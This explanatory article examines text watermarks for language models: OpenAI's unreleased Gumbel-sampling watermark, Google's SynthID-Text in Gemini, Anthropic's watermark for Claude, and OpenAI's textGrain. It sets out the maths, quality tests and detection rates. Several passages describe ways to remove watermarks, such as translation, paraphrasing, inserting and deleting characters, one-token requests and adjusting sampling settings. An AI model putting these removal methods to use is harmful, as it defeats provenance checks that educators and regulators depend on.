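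Every undetectable watermark needs some requirement like this. If a model gives one particular answer half the time, anyone who asks the question a few hundred times can notice if the watermark changes that frequency. The provider therefore has to leave common answers unmarked.

The stricter guarantee also makes the watermark easier to break by editing. With Gumbel sampling, the detector can use evidence from every surviving run of five tokens, anywhere in the text. Detecting the undetectable version's mark requires a long stretch to survive unchanged, since one edit in an opening changes all the numbers computed from it. Christ and colleagues also prove that a user who can specify how a reply begins can remove any undetectable watermark by requesting the text one token at a time, because a one-token reply has too little entropy to carry a mark. This takes one request per token, which is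 slow but requires no skill at rewriting.

### Ready for a year

OpenAI did not release its watermark. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the project for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the main passages. The Journal described the tool only as a slight change in how ChatGPT selects tokens, but Aaronson confirmed in a 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, that OpenAI "never deployed my method".

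According to internal documents the Journal had seen, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The figure is almost meaningless without a stated length, because any watermark that leaves some evidence per token will reach 99.9% at some length. Justin Fisher, a reader of Daily Nous, objected that "enough" might mean many books' worth. It is also unclear whether 99.9% was the share of marked texts detected or, as Aaronson uses the number, the confidence in a positive result. OpenAI's later system catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target, which gives a better idea of what to expect from a short essay.

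The Journal also reported that OpenAI had found the watermark had no effect on the quality of ChatGPT's text, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. This fits the mathematics, at least for single answers. So OpenAI probably didn't withhold the watermark because of quality, the usual objection to watermarks.

In April 2023, a survey commissioned by OpenAI found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% expected the technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quotes the question with that condition, but The Verge and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* omit it, which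 makes users sound more hostile to watermarks than they were. The survey measured how many users might switch to an unmarked competitor, but it did not measure how many would have left if every company had marked its text.

### Technical and commercial reasons

OpenAI gave its own reasons on the day of the Journal's report, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the method highly accurate and resistant to local changes such as paraphrasing, but "trivial" for bad actors to defeat. They could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. Deleting them works because the sampler computed R from sequences that included them. The tester computes R from different sequences, so the text scores no better than chance.

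This technical weakness was real, but Aaronson had already acknowledged it in the 2022 lecture, where he said that paraphrasing with another AI would defeat the watermark. He later gave the example of a student who requests an essay in French and runs it through Google Translate. He still wanted OpenAI to deploy the watermark. The weakness is a strong reason to withhold a watermark meant to catch propaganda operations, which can automate the rewriting, but a much weaker one if the targets are students who paste in an answer the night before a deadline. One Daily Nous reader with 15 years of teaching experience compared watermarks to speed limits, which reduce speeding even though a determined driver can ignore them.

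OpenAI also worried about the total number of false positives across a large volume of text. It was looking into cryptographically signed metadata, which it said would produce no false positives, but the metadata is lost when someone copies the words into another document. False positives are easier to reduce than circumvention, since Aaronson's formula implies that they become much rarer if the tester requires longer texts, though shorter texts then go untested.

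OpenAI was worried that a correct result could stigmatise non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. This is a reason for schools and employers to be careful about how they use a positive result, even from a perfect detector. Christ and colleagues note that style classifiers may also wrongly accuse non-native speakers more often than others. A watermark test does not depend on style, so a person who writes without the model has the same chance of a false alarm in any variety of English.

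OpenAI also said it had put audio and images first because it considered them riskier. That may explain why text got less attention, but it doesn't explain why a finished tool went unused for a year.

The commercial explanation has better support. Aaronson recalls that one of OpenAI's fears was that customers would hate watermarking and switch to a competing model. He invented the method and may favor it, but the survey shows that the company had asked its users about exactly this. Willison argued that watermarking made little sense for any one company, because it would lose customers and determined cheats could use another model.

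Events elsewhere support the same conclusion. Google put SynthID-Text, which Aaronson considers extremely similar to his proposal, into Gemini even though it is just as vulnerable to rewriting. When OpenAI began marking text in October 2026, it did so in the EU, to comply with a law that also binds its competitors there. People could still avoid detection by translating or rewording the text. OpenAI's newer system, textGrain, leaves room for fresh randomness, which plain Gumbel sampling lacks, so better engineering may have made the decision easier. But at least in Europe, the law removed the objection that OpenAI would lose users to a rival that didn't mark its text.

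## SynthID-Text in Gemini: a test on live users

While OpenAI's tool went unused, Google put a text watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot and tested it on the chatbot's users. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, describes the design and the test. The researchers all worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. To their knowledge, nobody had used a watermark of this kind at such a scale before.

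Like Aaronson's method, SynthID-Text changes only the sampler, and its usual setting is distortion-free. But it keeps some true randomness when it samples each token, so a user who repeats a request can get a different answer.

### A knockout tournament for every token

To choose each token, the software goes through five steps:

1. It hashes the key together with the last four tokens to get a seed.
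2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws candidates from the next-token distribution, two for a one-round tournament, four for two rounds, eight for three. A likely token can take several places.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
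5. It pairs the winners again, using the next round's scores, until one token is left. That token goes into the text.

In this example, the text opens with "The weather today was cold and", there are three rounds, and only four words can come next. The last column shows how likely each word is to win, given these scores.

| Token | Model's probability | Scores in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of winning |
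|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 40% | 0, 1, 0 | 10.5% |
| overcast | 30% | 1, 0, 1 | 27.6% |
| damp | 20% | 1, 1, 1 | 59.3% |
| windy | 10% | 0, 1, 0 | 2.6% |

If the software draws "grey" three times, "overcast" and "damp" twice each and "windy" once, the bracket could run like this:

| Round | Match | Scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey v overcast | 0–1 | overcast |
| 1 | grey v windy | 0–0 | grey, by coin toss |
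| 1 | damp v grey | 1–0 | damp |
| 1 | overcast v damp | 1–1 | overcast, by coin toss |
| 2 | overcast v grey | 0–1 | grey |
| 2 | damp v overcast | 1–0 | damp |
| 3 | grey v damp | 0–1 | damp |

A tester with the key can recompute the scores for "damp" and find three ones, compared with an average of 1.5 for a word chosen without the key.

The winning probabilities come from a short formula. Let G be the combined probability of all tokens that score 1 in a round. A token that scores 1 beats every token that scores 0 and wins half its matches against the other ones. A token that scores 0 can win only by coin toss, against another zero. One round therefore changes a token's probability from p to

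p′ = p(1 + g − G)

where g is the token's own score. In round 1 of the example G is 0.5, so "damp" rises from 20% to 30% and "grey" falls from 40% to 20%.

The formula also makes the method practical. Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. Instead, the software can apply the formula to the whole distribution 30 times and draw one token at the end.

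### Two competitors or more

The formula shows why the tournament is distortion-free. Each token scores 1 under half of all possible keys, so g and G both average one half and cancel out, leaving p. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), which restates Google's proofs, confirms that this holds for any number of rounds as long as each round's scores are independent of the others.

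SynthID-Text preserves each token's average probability only when exactly two tokens compete in each match. Suppose the right digit in a calculation has a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%. In a one-round tournament with two competitors, the wrong digit's chance of winning is 1.99% if it alone scores 1, 0.01% if the right digit alone does, and 1% if they tie, for an average of 1%. With three competitors, the figures are 2.97%, 0.0001% and 1%, and the average rises to 1.24%. Google offers larger matches, which distort the output, for cases where detection matters more than quality. This strengthened version reduced some models' accuracy in the medical tests by Rieff and colleagues.

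Even with two competitors, the guarantee covers only one token at a time. As with Gumbel sampling, repeated phrases get the same scores, which can make the text loop. SynthID-Text avoids this with repeated-context masking, a technique from earlier work. The software records every four-token context it has used for the watermark, and when one recurs, it draws the next token without the watermark. The probability of each complete answer, averaged over keys, is then the same as it would be without watermarking.

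The provider has to decide how long to keep the list. In most of Google's experiments the software cleared it after each answer, so the next answer to the same question started with the same scores. By the formula above, two runs that use thirty rounds and the same key will agree at least nine times in ten when they face the same 50/50 choice in the same context, compared with five in ten without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of diversity between answers. Keeping the list longer would reduce the loss, but the software would have to store and search more contexts and would leave more tokens unmarked.

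### Twenty million answers

In the live experiment, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the unwatermarked version. Users could rate any answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers analysed about 20 million answers from the two groups and calculated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates as shares of all ratings. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were well within the 95% confidence intervals. Google concluded that any difference in quality was negligible and put the distortion-free version into Gemini and its paid tier, Gemini Advanced.

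The test covered 20 million answers, but its statistical power depends on how many of them people rated. The article does not give that number, the two rates or the width of the intervals. The table shows, for different shares of rated answers, the smallest drop in the thumbs-up share that the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes about as many thumbs down as up, which is the case in which a drop is hardest to detect.

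| Share of answers rated | Ratings in each group | Smallest drop the test would usually catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.6 points |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2.0 points |

The true effect could be larger than the observed difference of 0.01%. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, the test rules out a large loss of quality but could easily miss a drop of a third of a percentage point.

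A loss confined to one kind of task would be even harder to detect. Suppose one rated answer in 20 contains a program and the watermark breaks 4% of those programs. Even if every affected user switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the overall share of thumbs-up ratings would fall by only 0.2 points. The test would reliably detect that drop only if people rated about a tenth of all answers. Yet a 4% failure rate would be a serious problem for programmers. The article does not break the ratings down by task.

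Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a coarse measure. People notice a clumsy or unhelpful answer, but many can't tell that an explanation misuses a medical term or that a program fails on unusual input. Google randomly assigned queries, not users, so the same person could get watermarked and unwatermarked answers on the same day. The experiment therefore could not show whether people grow tired of less varied answers or use Gemini less over several months.

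### Other evidence on quality

Google also ran a smaller test and published the data, so outsiders can check it. Raters compared the watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B, a small open-weight Google model, gave to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that call for explanations of several sentences. The raters judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. The researchers found no significant difference on any of the five, whether or not they counted ties.

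This test was too small to rule out a slight preference. If half of the 3,000 comparisons were ties, the test would usually fail to detect a preference weaker than about 54 to 46. Perplexity and standard benchmarks showed no significant difference either.

For code and long reasoning, the mathematics gives stronger grounds than the ratings for thinking that the watermark preserves quality. If the watermark leaves the probability of every complete program unchanged on average over keys, it also leaves the chance of a working program unchanged. The live test then mainly checks that Google implemented the method properly. Independent results are consistent with this. Distortion-free SynthID preserved accuracy well in the medical study, and *TextSeal* reports no loss for Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks, including reasoning tasks, and no perceptible difference in 6,000 human comparisons across five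 languages. However, *TextSeal* tested Meta's own distortion-free watermark, not Google's.

The guarantee covers only a single attempt, which is a limitation for this kind of work. A programmer who resends a request after the first answer fails is more likely to get the same faulty program than without the watermark. Software that generates several solutions and keeps the best one also gains less from each extra attempt. Ratings of single answers would barely reflect either problem.

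### Speed

A watermark for a service with millions of users also has to use few computing resources, as Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's authors, told Axios for *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). On four of Google's AI chips, Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with a 30-round tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and a green list 0.28%. For a 200-token answer, the tournament adds about 18 milliseconds to roughly three seconds. The percentage increase shrinks as models grow, because the tournament takes the same amount of computation regardless of model size.

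Large services often speed up generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. A watermark can interfere with this, so Google developed one method that keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the service, and a second that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. Google tested the second method with Gemma 2B proposing three tokens at a time to Gemma 7B, which accepted about as many as it did without a watermark.

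### Detection by length and temperature

The simplest detector averages the scores of every token over all rounds. Unmarked text should average 0.5. One round raises the expected score of the winning token by

¼ (1 − Σp²)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The rise is 0.125 for a 50/50 choice and only 0.005 for a 99/1 choice. Later rounds add less, because earlier ones have already used up some of the entropy.

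The formula also implies that a lower temperature makes the watermark harder to detect. Suppose every choice in a text is 80/20 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the choices become about 94/6, and the watermark raises the score by 0.028 instead of 0.08. With a single round, marked text would reach the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate after about 210 tokens on average at the higher temperature and about 1,770 at the lower one. Thirty rounds reduce both numbers, but text generated at the lower temperature still needs to be longer.

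Google measured detection on ELI5 answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. At a 1% false-positive rate, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts than Gumbel sampling at the same length. Its lead was larger at low temperatures and narrowed when entropy was high. In its distorting setting, it detected substantially more 200-token texts than a green-list watermark with the same effect on perplexity.

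*TextSeal* disputes the ranking. It cites a large 2025 comparison in which Gumbel sampling offered by far the best balance of detection and quality. In its own tests on 400-token ELI5 answers from Qwen3.5-27B, Meta's variant of Gumbel sampling beat SynthID at every level of diversity. Google and Meta each found their own design better, using different models and settings. Google also scored SynthID-Text with a detector trained on marked and unmarked texts, which may explain part of SynthID-Text's lead in Google's tests.

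The trained detector makes the false-positive rate less certain too. Google set the threshold so that 1% of human-written ELI5 answers would exceed it, but that rate may not hold for other kinds of human writing. Some simpler scoring methods for SynthID-Text have a theoretical guarantee on the false-positive rate. Google also describes a detector that leaves uncertain texts unclassified. Among the texts it does classify, it can detect 95% of marked ones at a 1% false-positive rate. Short texts are the most likely to be left unclassified.

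These figures may overstate how detectable the watermark is in Gemini itself. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, which leaves less room for a watermark. In the medical tests, distortion-free SynthID was likewise much harder to detect in the larger of the two Llama models. The Nature article gives no detection rates for Gemini.

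The authors also acknowledge that all such watermarks require the cooperation of the company running the model, and that editing or paraphrasing weakens them. They add that attackers may learn to imitate or remove the watermark. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the watermark in May, it said the method worked best on long, varied responses such as essays and theatre scripts.

### Open code, closed detector

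On the day the paper came out, Google released SynthID-Text for anyone to use. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) explains how developers can add it to their own models through Transformers, a software library. Developers choose 20 to 30 secret random numbers, one for each round, and train a detector on at least 10,000 examples. Models with the same tokenizer can share a key and a detector. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* provides research code under a free licence but warns against using it in real products. Anthropic later used the same method for Claude.

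The release lets a company mark and test its own text, but it doesn't help others test Gemini's text, because Google keeps its key secret. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that Gemini gave only yes-or-no verdicts, without the underlying scores, so the study had to use the open-source version on Gemma 2 to measure how well the watermark withstands editing.

Access to a detector has since widened for other media but narrowed for text. Google first opened a web portal, *SynthID Detector*, to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. In November 2025 the company's *SynthID* page still invited users to upload a "text snippet" as well as images, video and audio. Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only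 photos, video and audio among the files the portal accepts. The checks built into Gemini, Search and Chrome cover the same three media, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

It is harder to establish which Gemini text has the watermark. In 2024 Google said that it marked text in the Gemini app and on its website. Outside researchers tested for the watermark by sending many prompts and looking for statistical traces in the replies, which doesn't require a key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports that this test clearly found SynthID-Text in a marked version of Gemma 7B, but found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash when accessed through the API that other companies use to build on Google's models. Such a test can reveal whether a service marks its output, but not whether a particular essay came from that service.

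In 2026 the developer of a small online game started a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer needed an answer to comply with the EU's marking rules, whose code of practice Google had signed in July. A Google employee first replied that the API did not mark text and that Google had no plans to change this. In August the employee corrected this, saying that Google did mark text from the API and from two of its developer tools, AI Studio and Antigravity. If the 2024 test was right, Google must have extended the watermark since then, but it declined to give dates for individual models. Other developers asked whether the mark also covers Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and whether structured output or the thinking level affects it, but Google's later reply did not address these questions.

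That reply also confirmed that no public tool can check text from the API for the watermark. Google Cloud has a detection service in private preview, but its documentation, *Detect AI-generated images*, covers only images. Google says it is developing a text version but has no release date to share.

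## Claude's watermark and the dispute over quality

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text caused an outcry. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years without a comparable reaction. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that thousands of people joined the online discussion within days, and the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The most prominent complaint was that the watermark would make Claude's output worse, especially its code.

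### What Anthropic put in place

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 has watermarked its text from launch in all of Anthropic's products, including the chat app, the API and the programming tool Claude Code. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Customers can't switch it off on any of them, as Cornelißen reports in *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026).

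Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because, it said, it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Critics found this hard to believe of such a large company. OpenAI's text watermark, which followed in October, started in the EU, so a regional limit is possible. It may not be simple, though, since a company in Texas can use Claude's API to write to customers in France.

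In August, Claude's older models had no watermark, and Anthropic said it would add one over the coming months. On 3 November it added the watermark to four of them, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. By early December, Anthropic's support page showed text watermarks for all 19 models it listed, going back to Opus 3. Changing the sampling settings can remove the watermark, but only on the six older models that let customers adjust them. From Opus 4.7 on, the API rejects any request that sets them.

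Anthropic also promised a detection API "soon". By December it was available only as a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus some companies that have to check their own Claude output. Stellman pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that others still had no way to test a text. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date.

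### What a positive result means

The watermark affects only the words that Claude chooses, so text that Claude has only checked for grammar carries almost none of it, and exact facts carry little. In a program, much of Claude's freedom to choose is in places like the comments. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the new version.

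Many uses fall between a grammar check and a full rewrite, and in those cases detection depends on the length of the text. Suppose Claude freely chose one word in four and copied the rest. The average evidence per token falls to a quarter, so a tester needs 16 times as much text. If 200 tokens were enough for a passage Claude wrote alone, this one would need about 3,200 tokens, or 2,400 words.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves, then add an AI watermark to it by having Claude clean it up or translate it. A long report that Claude has polished throughout could well test positive, but some critics exaggerated the risk for a short letter with corrected commas when they concluded that nobody could safely use Claude for proofreading any more. Anthropic accepts that the test cannot distinguish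 "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody knows how often the detector flags human writing that Claude has edited.

### Average quality

John Gruber, a technology writer, made the most widely discussed case against the watermark in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He finds it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to mark its text. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" is a different sentence from "He jumped at the opportunity". He concludes that a method that sometimes favors a word other than the model's best choice must make the text worse to some degree.

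Anthropic replies that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. It compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as random as before, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from. Anthropic also says it saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests.

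Anthropic has the better argument on average quality, provided that Claude uses SynthID-Text's distortion-free setting. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let q(y) be the quality of that answer by any standard, including Gruber's. The average quality is

Σ P(y) q(y)

over all possible answers. With repeated-context masking, the distortion-free setting leaves every P(y) unchanged on average over keys, so the sum doesn't change either. This covers differences in tone that are too small for any survey to detect. It also means that the argument doesn't rest on Google's thumbs-up test, which Gruber criticises with some justice, since few people would give a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" was the better fit.

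Gruber's essay explains watermarking through green and red lists, and his reasoning works better for that design than for SynthID-Text. A green list raises the average chance of unlikely words, as in the calculation where the risk of a wrong digit rose from 1% to 2.3%. SynthID-Text doesn't raise that average when each match has two competitors.

An unmarked model doesn't always choose its best word either. In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber agrees that a model writes worse if it always takes the most likely word. He objects that ordinary randomness is meant to improve the text and the watermark's randomness is not. That is true, but the purpose of a random number doesn't change how likely each word is. In Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, Daniel Jalkut similarly argues that the model has no "one true token"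 and that a keyed choice is as likely to improve a sentence as to spoil it.

Gruber also argues that good prose needs to be as exact as code, which Anthropic says it marks less. But SynthID-Text treats prose and code the same way. If the model gives two words equal probability, it would choose between them at random without a watermark too, even where a careful writer would prefer one.

The proviso about the setting matters because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's description fits the distortion-free version, but the company has not disclosed the watermark's strength or whether it switches off below some level of entropy. It also gives no figures from its internal tests. Gruber thinks Anthropic would show examples if the claim were true. Nemecek and colleagues ask for similar but more useful evidence, matched answers from Claude with and without the watermark. They say a provider could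 produce these by changing one configuration setting, yet none has released any.

So they tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models instead. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with the watermark, without it, and without it again from a different random seed, to show how much two ordinary runs differ. The models also wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems.

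| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| AI judge's win rate for marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Correct programs, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct programs, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

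The detection rates are for a 1% false-positive rate. The watermark affected prose no more than a new random seed did. Llama's three-point loss on code is too large to explain easily by chance, but it is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which is only that quality stays the same on average over keys. Programs often reuse the same short phrases, so one unlucky preference under the key in use could affect many programs. A company that keeps one key for a long time faces the same risk, and programmers using Claude would have no unmarked version for comparison.

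The detector did little better than guessing on the marked code, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The programs left few choices about what to write, and most were short.

### The answer a particular user gets

A watermark that preserves the average can still change what one person receives. With the watermark's key, a user may get "overcast" where an ordinary random draw would have given "grey". The changed word will sometimes be worse and sometimes better, and nobody can tell which from the answer.

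Anthropic compares the watermark to Monopoly players who take their rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit and then moving on to the next. Claude's watermark instead reuses the same number whenever the same few words come before, as if landing on a given square always produced the same next roll. The comparison leaves out this difference, which matters when someone asks the same question more than once.

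In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for this effect in Claude without the key. The test gave Claude 40-digit numbers that differed only in their last digit. Claude had to copy each number into a sentence and end the sentence with plums, limes, dates or kiwis. In September, before Anthropic began watermarking Sonnet 5, the share of answers with that model's most common fruit varied by 12 percentage points depending on the last digit. In November, after watermarking began, the same prompts produced a spread of 47 points. The pattern closely matched that of Fable 5.1, which had carried a watermark since its launch.

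This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. An unmarked open model, Qwen3-8B, had a spread of 59 points in a similar test, so a large spread alone does not show that a model is watermarked. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence, but Haiku 4.5 did not change when Anthropic marked it, and Desyatirikov cannot say why. Under rules fixed in advance, the results for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 both counted as inconclusive. Fable 5.1 refused requests with some final digits more often than others, which alone could have created a pattern. Sonnet 5.5, which was marked from launch, met the detection rule. If the watermark caused these patterns, Anthropic does not use a fresh key for every request.

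That would support the best technical argument on the critics' side. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, points out that the reassuring human tests judged single answers, while people often press the retry button. Suppose someone asks for a new ending to a sentence, and the model has a 50/50 choice between two endings, only one of which will please them. The first reply pleases half the time with or without a watermark, so average quality is the same. If the person retries once, an unmarked model offers the right ending in at least one of the two replies 75% of the time. With SynthID-Text at 30 rounds, the same key and no memory of earlier answers, the second reply repeats the first at least 90% of the time, so the chance of getting the right ending within two tries is at most 55%.

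Once one word differs between two answers, the words after it depend on a different context, so longer answers diverge. Watermarked answers to the same prompt should therefore be most alike at the start. Keyvan cites a small test by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, who applied SynthID-Text to an open model and asked it five times for an account of a seaside holiday. Four replies began with almost the same words, whereas three of the unmarked replies opened differently. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the loss of diversity that Google acknowledged.

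Users can also check a fact by asking a model the same question several times. They may trust a date more if the model gives it five times than if it gives three different dates. Keyvan notes that a watermark makes this agreement less informative, because the five answers are no longer independent. Anthropic reports no loss of creativity, but it doesn't say whether it compared repeated answers to the same request.

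### The right to unmarked text

Some critics would object even if the watermark did no harm. Gruber finds it offensive that anything but his own needs should influence text written for him, and he points out that Claude marks private conversations that nobody else will read. Siegler, another technology writer, considers the manipulation worse if users don't notice it. Reece (2026), a blogger, lists worse quality as "maybe", false positives for quoted or lightly edited text as "likely", and centralised control of the keys, which no quality test can address, as "yes".

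The best defence of watermarking every reply is that there is no way to tell, while Claude is writing, whether a reply will stay in the chat or end up in a student's essay. If users could switch the watermark off, the people it is meant to catch would do so. Users have never been able to choose the random numbers behind an answer, so it is also hard to say what they lose if quality stays the same. But these arguments don't justify keeping the settings secret or the detector closed. Gruber says a useful watermark would be one that anyone can check.

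Privacy is a more concrete concern for users. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a person, an organisation or a chat, and the published SynthID-Text method carries no such information. But a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key fits. Nemecek and colleagues say that no outside experiment could show whether Anthropic does this. An independent auditor would have to inspect how the company assigns its keys, and no organisation yet exists to do that.

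## textGrain in ChatGPT: a budget for the mark and its price in serving

Users of Gemini and Claude cannot tell how much the watermark reduces the variety of the replies they get. OpenAI's second text watermark, textGrain, makes that reduction a setting. OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026, together with a technical report by Xiang Li, Weijie Su and colleagues, and said it would add the watermark to ChatGPT's replies in the EU over the following weeks. textGrain is distortion-free, like Aaronson's method and the usual version of SynthID-Text, but adds an entropy budget, which limits how much of each word choice the key can determine.

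### How the key spends its budget

樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview with Li for China Science Daily, gives the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. Under any one key, the choice has 0.88 bits of entropy instead of 1, a 12% loss. With textGrain, the provider sets the maximum percentage loss, called β, and the software calculates probabilities that stay within it.

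For every token, the software goes through four steps:

1. It hashes the key with the last few tokens. From the result, it divides the vocabulary into blocks, fills a table with random-looking values (a row for each block and m columns), and picks one column.
2. It adds up the model's probabilities for the tokens in each block.
3. It spreads each block's probability across the columns, putting as much as it can into cells with high values. Each row must add up to the block's probability and each column to 1/m, and the result may remove at most a fraction β of the token's entropy.
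4. It takes the new block probabilities from the chosen column, draws a block with a fresh random number, and then draws a token from that block in the model's own proportions.

Step 3 is an optimal-transport problem, a type of calculation that mathematicians first developed for moving goods between places at the lowest cost. This step moves probability instead of goods, and the keyed values set the penalty for each route.

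The table shows this step for the text "The weather today was cold and". The words "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and are in separate blocks, there are two columns, and β is 0.25.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed value for "grey" | 1.2 | −0.3 | |
| Keyed value for "overcast" | −0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Probability placed for "grey" | 39.3% | 10.7% | 50% |
| Probability placed for "overcast" | 10.7% | 39.3% | 50% |

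If the key selects column 1, "grey" has about a 79% chance and "overcast" 21%. The entropy of that choice is 0.75 bits, so the key has used a quarter of the original bit. A fresh random number then determines which of the two words appears, so the same request can still produce a different answer.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, write the rule for a token w in block b, once the key has picked column j, as

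Q(w) = m × π(b, j) × p(w) / P(b)

where π(b, j) is the probability placed in that cell, p(w) is the model's probability for the token and P(b) is the total for its block. The columns are equally likely across keys, so the average of m × π(b, j) is the row total, P(b). This cancels the P(b) below the line and leaves p(w), so the scheme is distortion-free for any β.

The next table shows the effect of different budgets if every token were a 50/50 choice. The last column gives the text length at which the count of favoured words would, on average, reach four standard deviations above chance.

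| β | Probabilities under one key | Chance that a retry changes the word | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 50% | no signal |
| 0.12 | 70/30 | 42% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 79/21 | 34% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 89/11 | 20% | 26 |
| 0.75 | 96/4 | 8% | 19 |
| 1 | 100/0 | 0% | 16 |

Raising β from 0.12 to 0.5 cuts the required text length by about three quarters. Raising it to 1, which in this example gives the same result as Aaronson's Gumbel sampling, saves only ten more tokens and removes all remaining variety. A provider that can accept slightly longer texts therefore has good reason to keep β well below 1.

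Earlier designs also kept some randomness, but their settings did not directly specify how much the watermark removed. A SynthID-Text provider, for instance, chooses the number of tournament rounds and then has to calculate or measure the effect on diversity.

### Why evidence cannot exceed the budget

The budget also limits what the tester can learn. Let P be the model's distribution for the next token and Q the distribution once the key is fixed. A word w gives the tester log₂(Q(w)/P(w)) bits of evidence, which is positive if the key made the word more likely and negative if it made it less likely. The average over all words and keys is

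average of Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/P(w)) = H(P) − average of H(Q)

where H is the entropy. To see why, split the logarithm in two. The part with log₂ Q(w) gives minus the average entropy of Q. In the other part, Q appears only multiplied by −log₂ P(w), and because the average of Q over all keys is P, that part comes to H(P). The right-hand side is therefore the entropy before the key minus the entropy after it, which is the amount the key removed.

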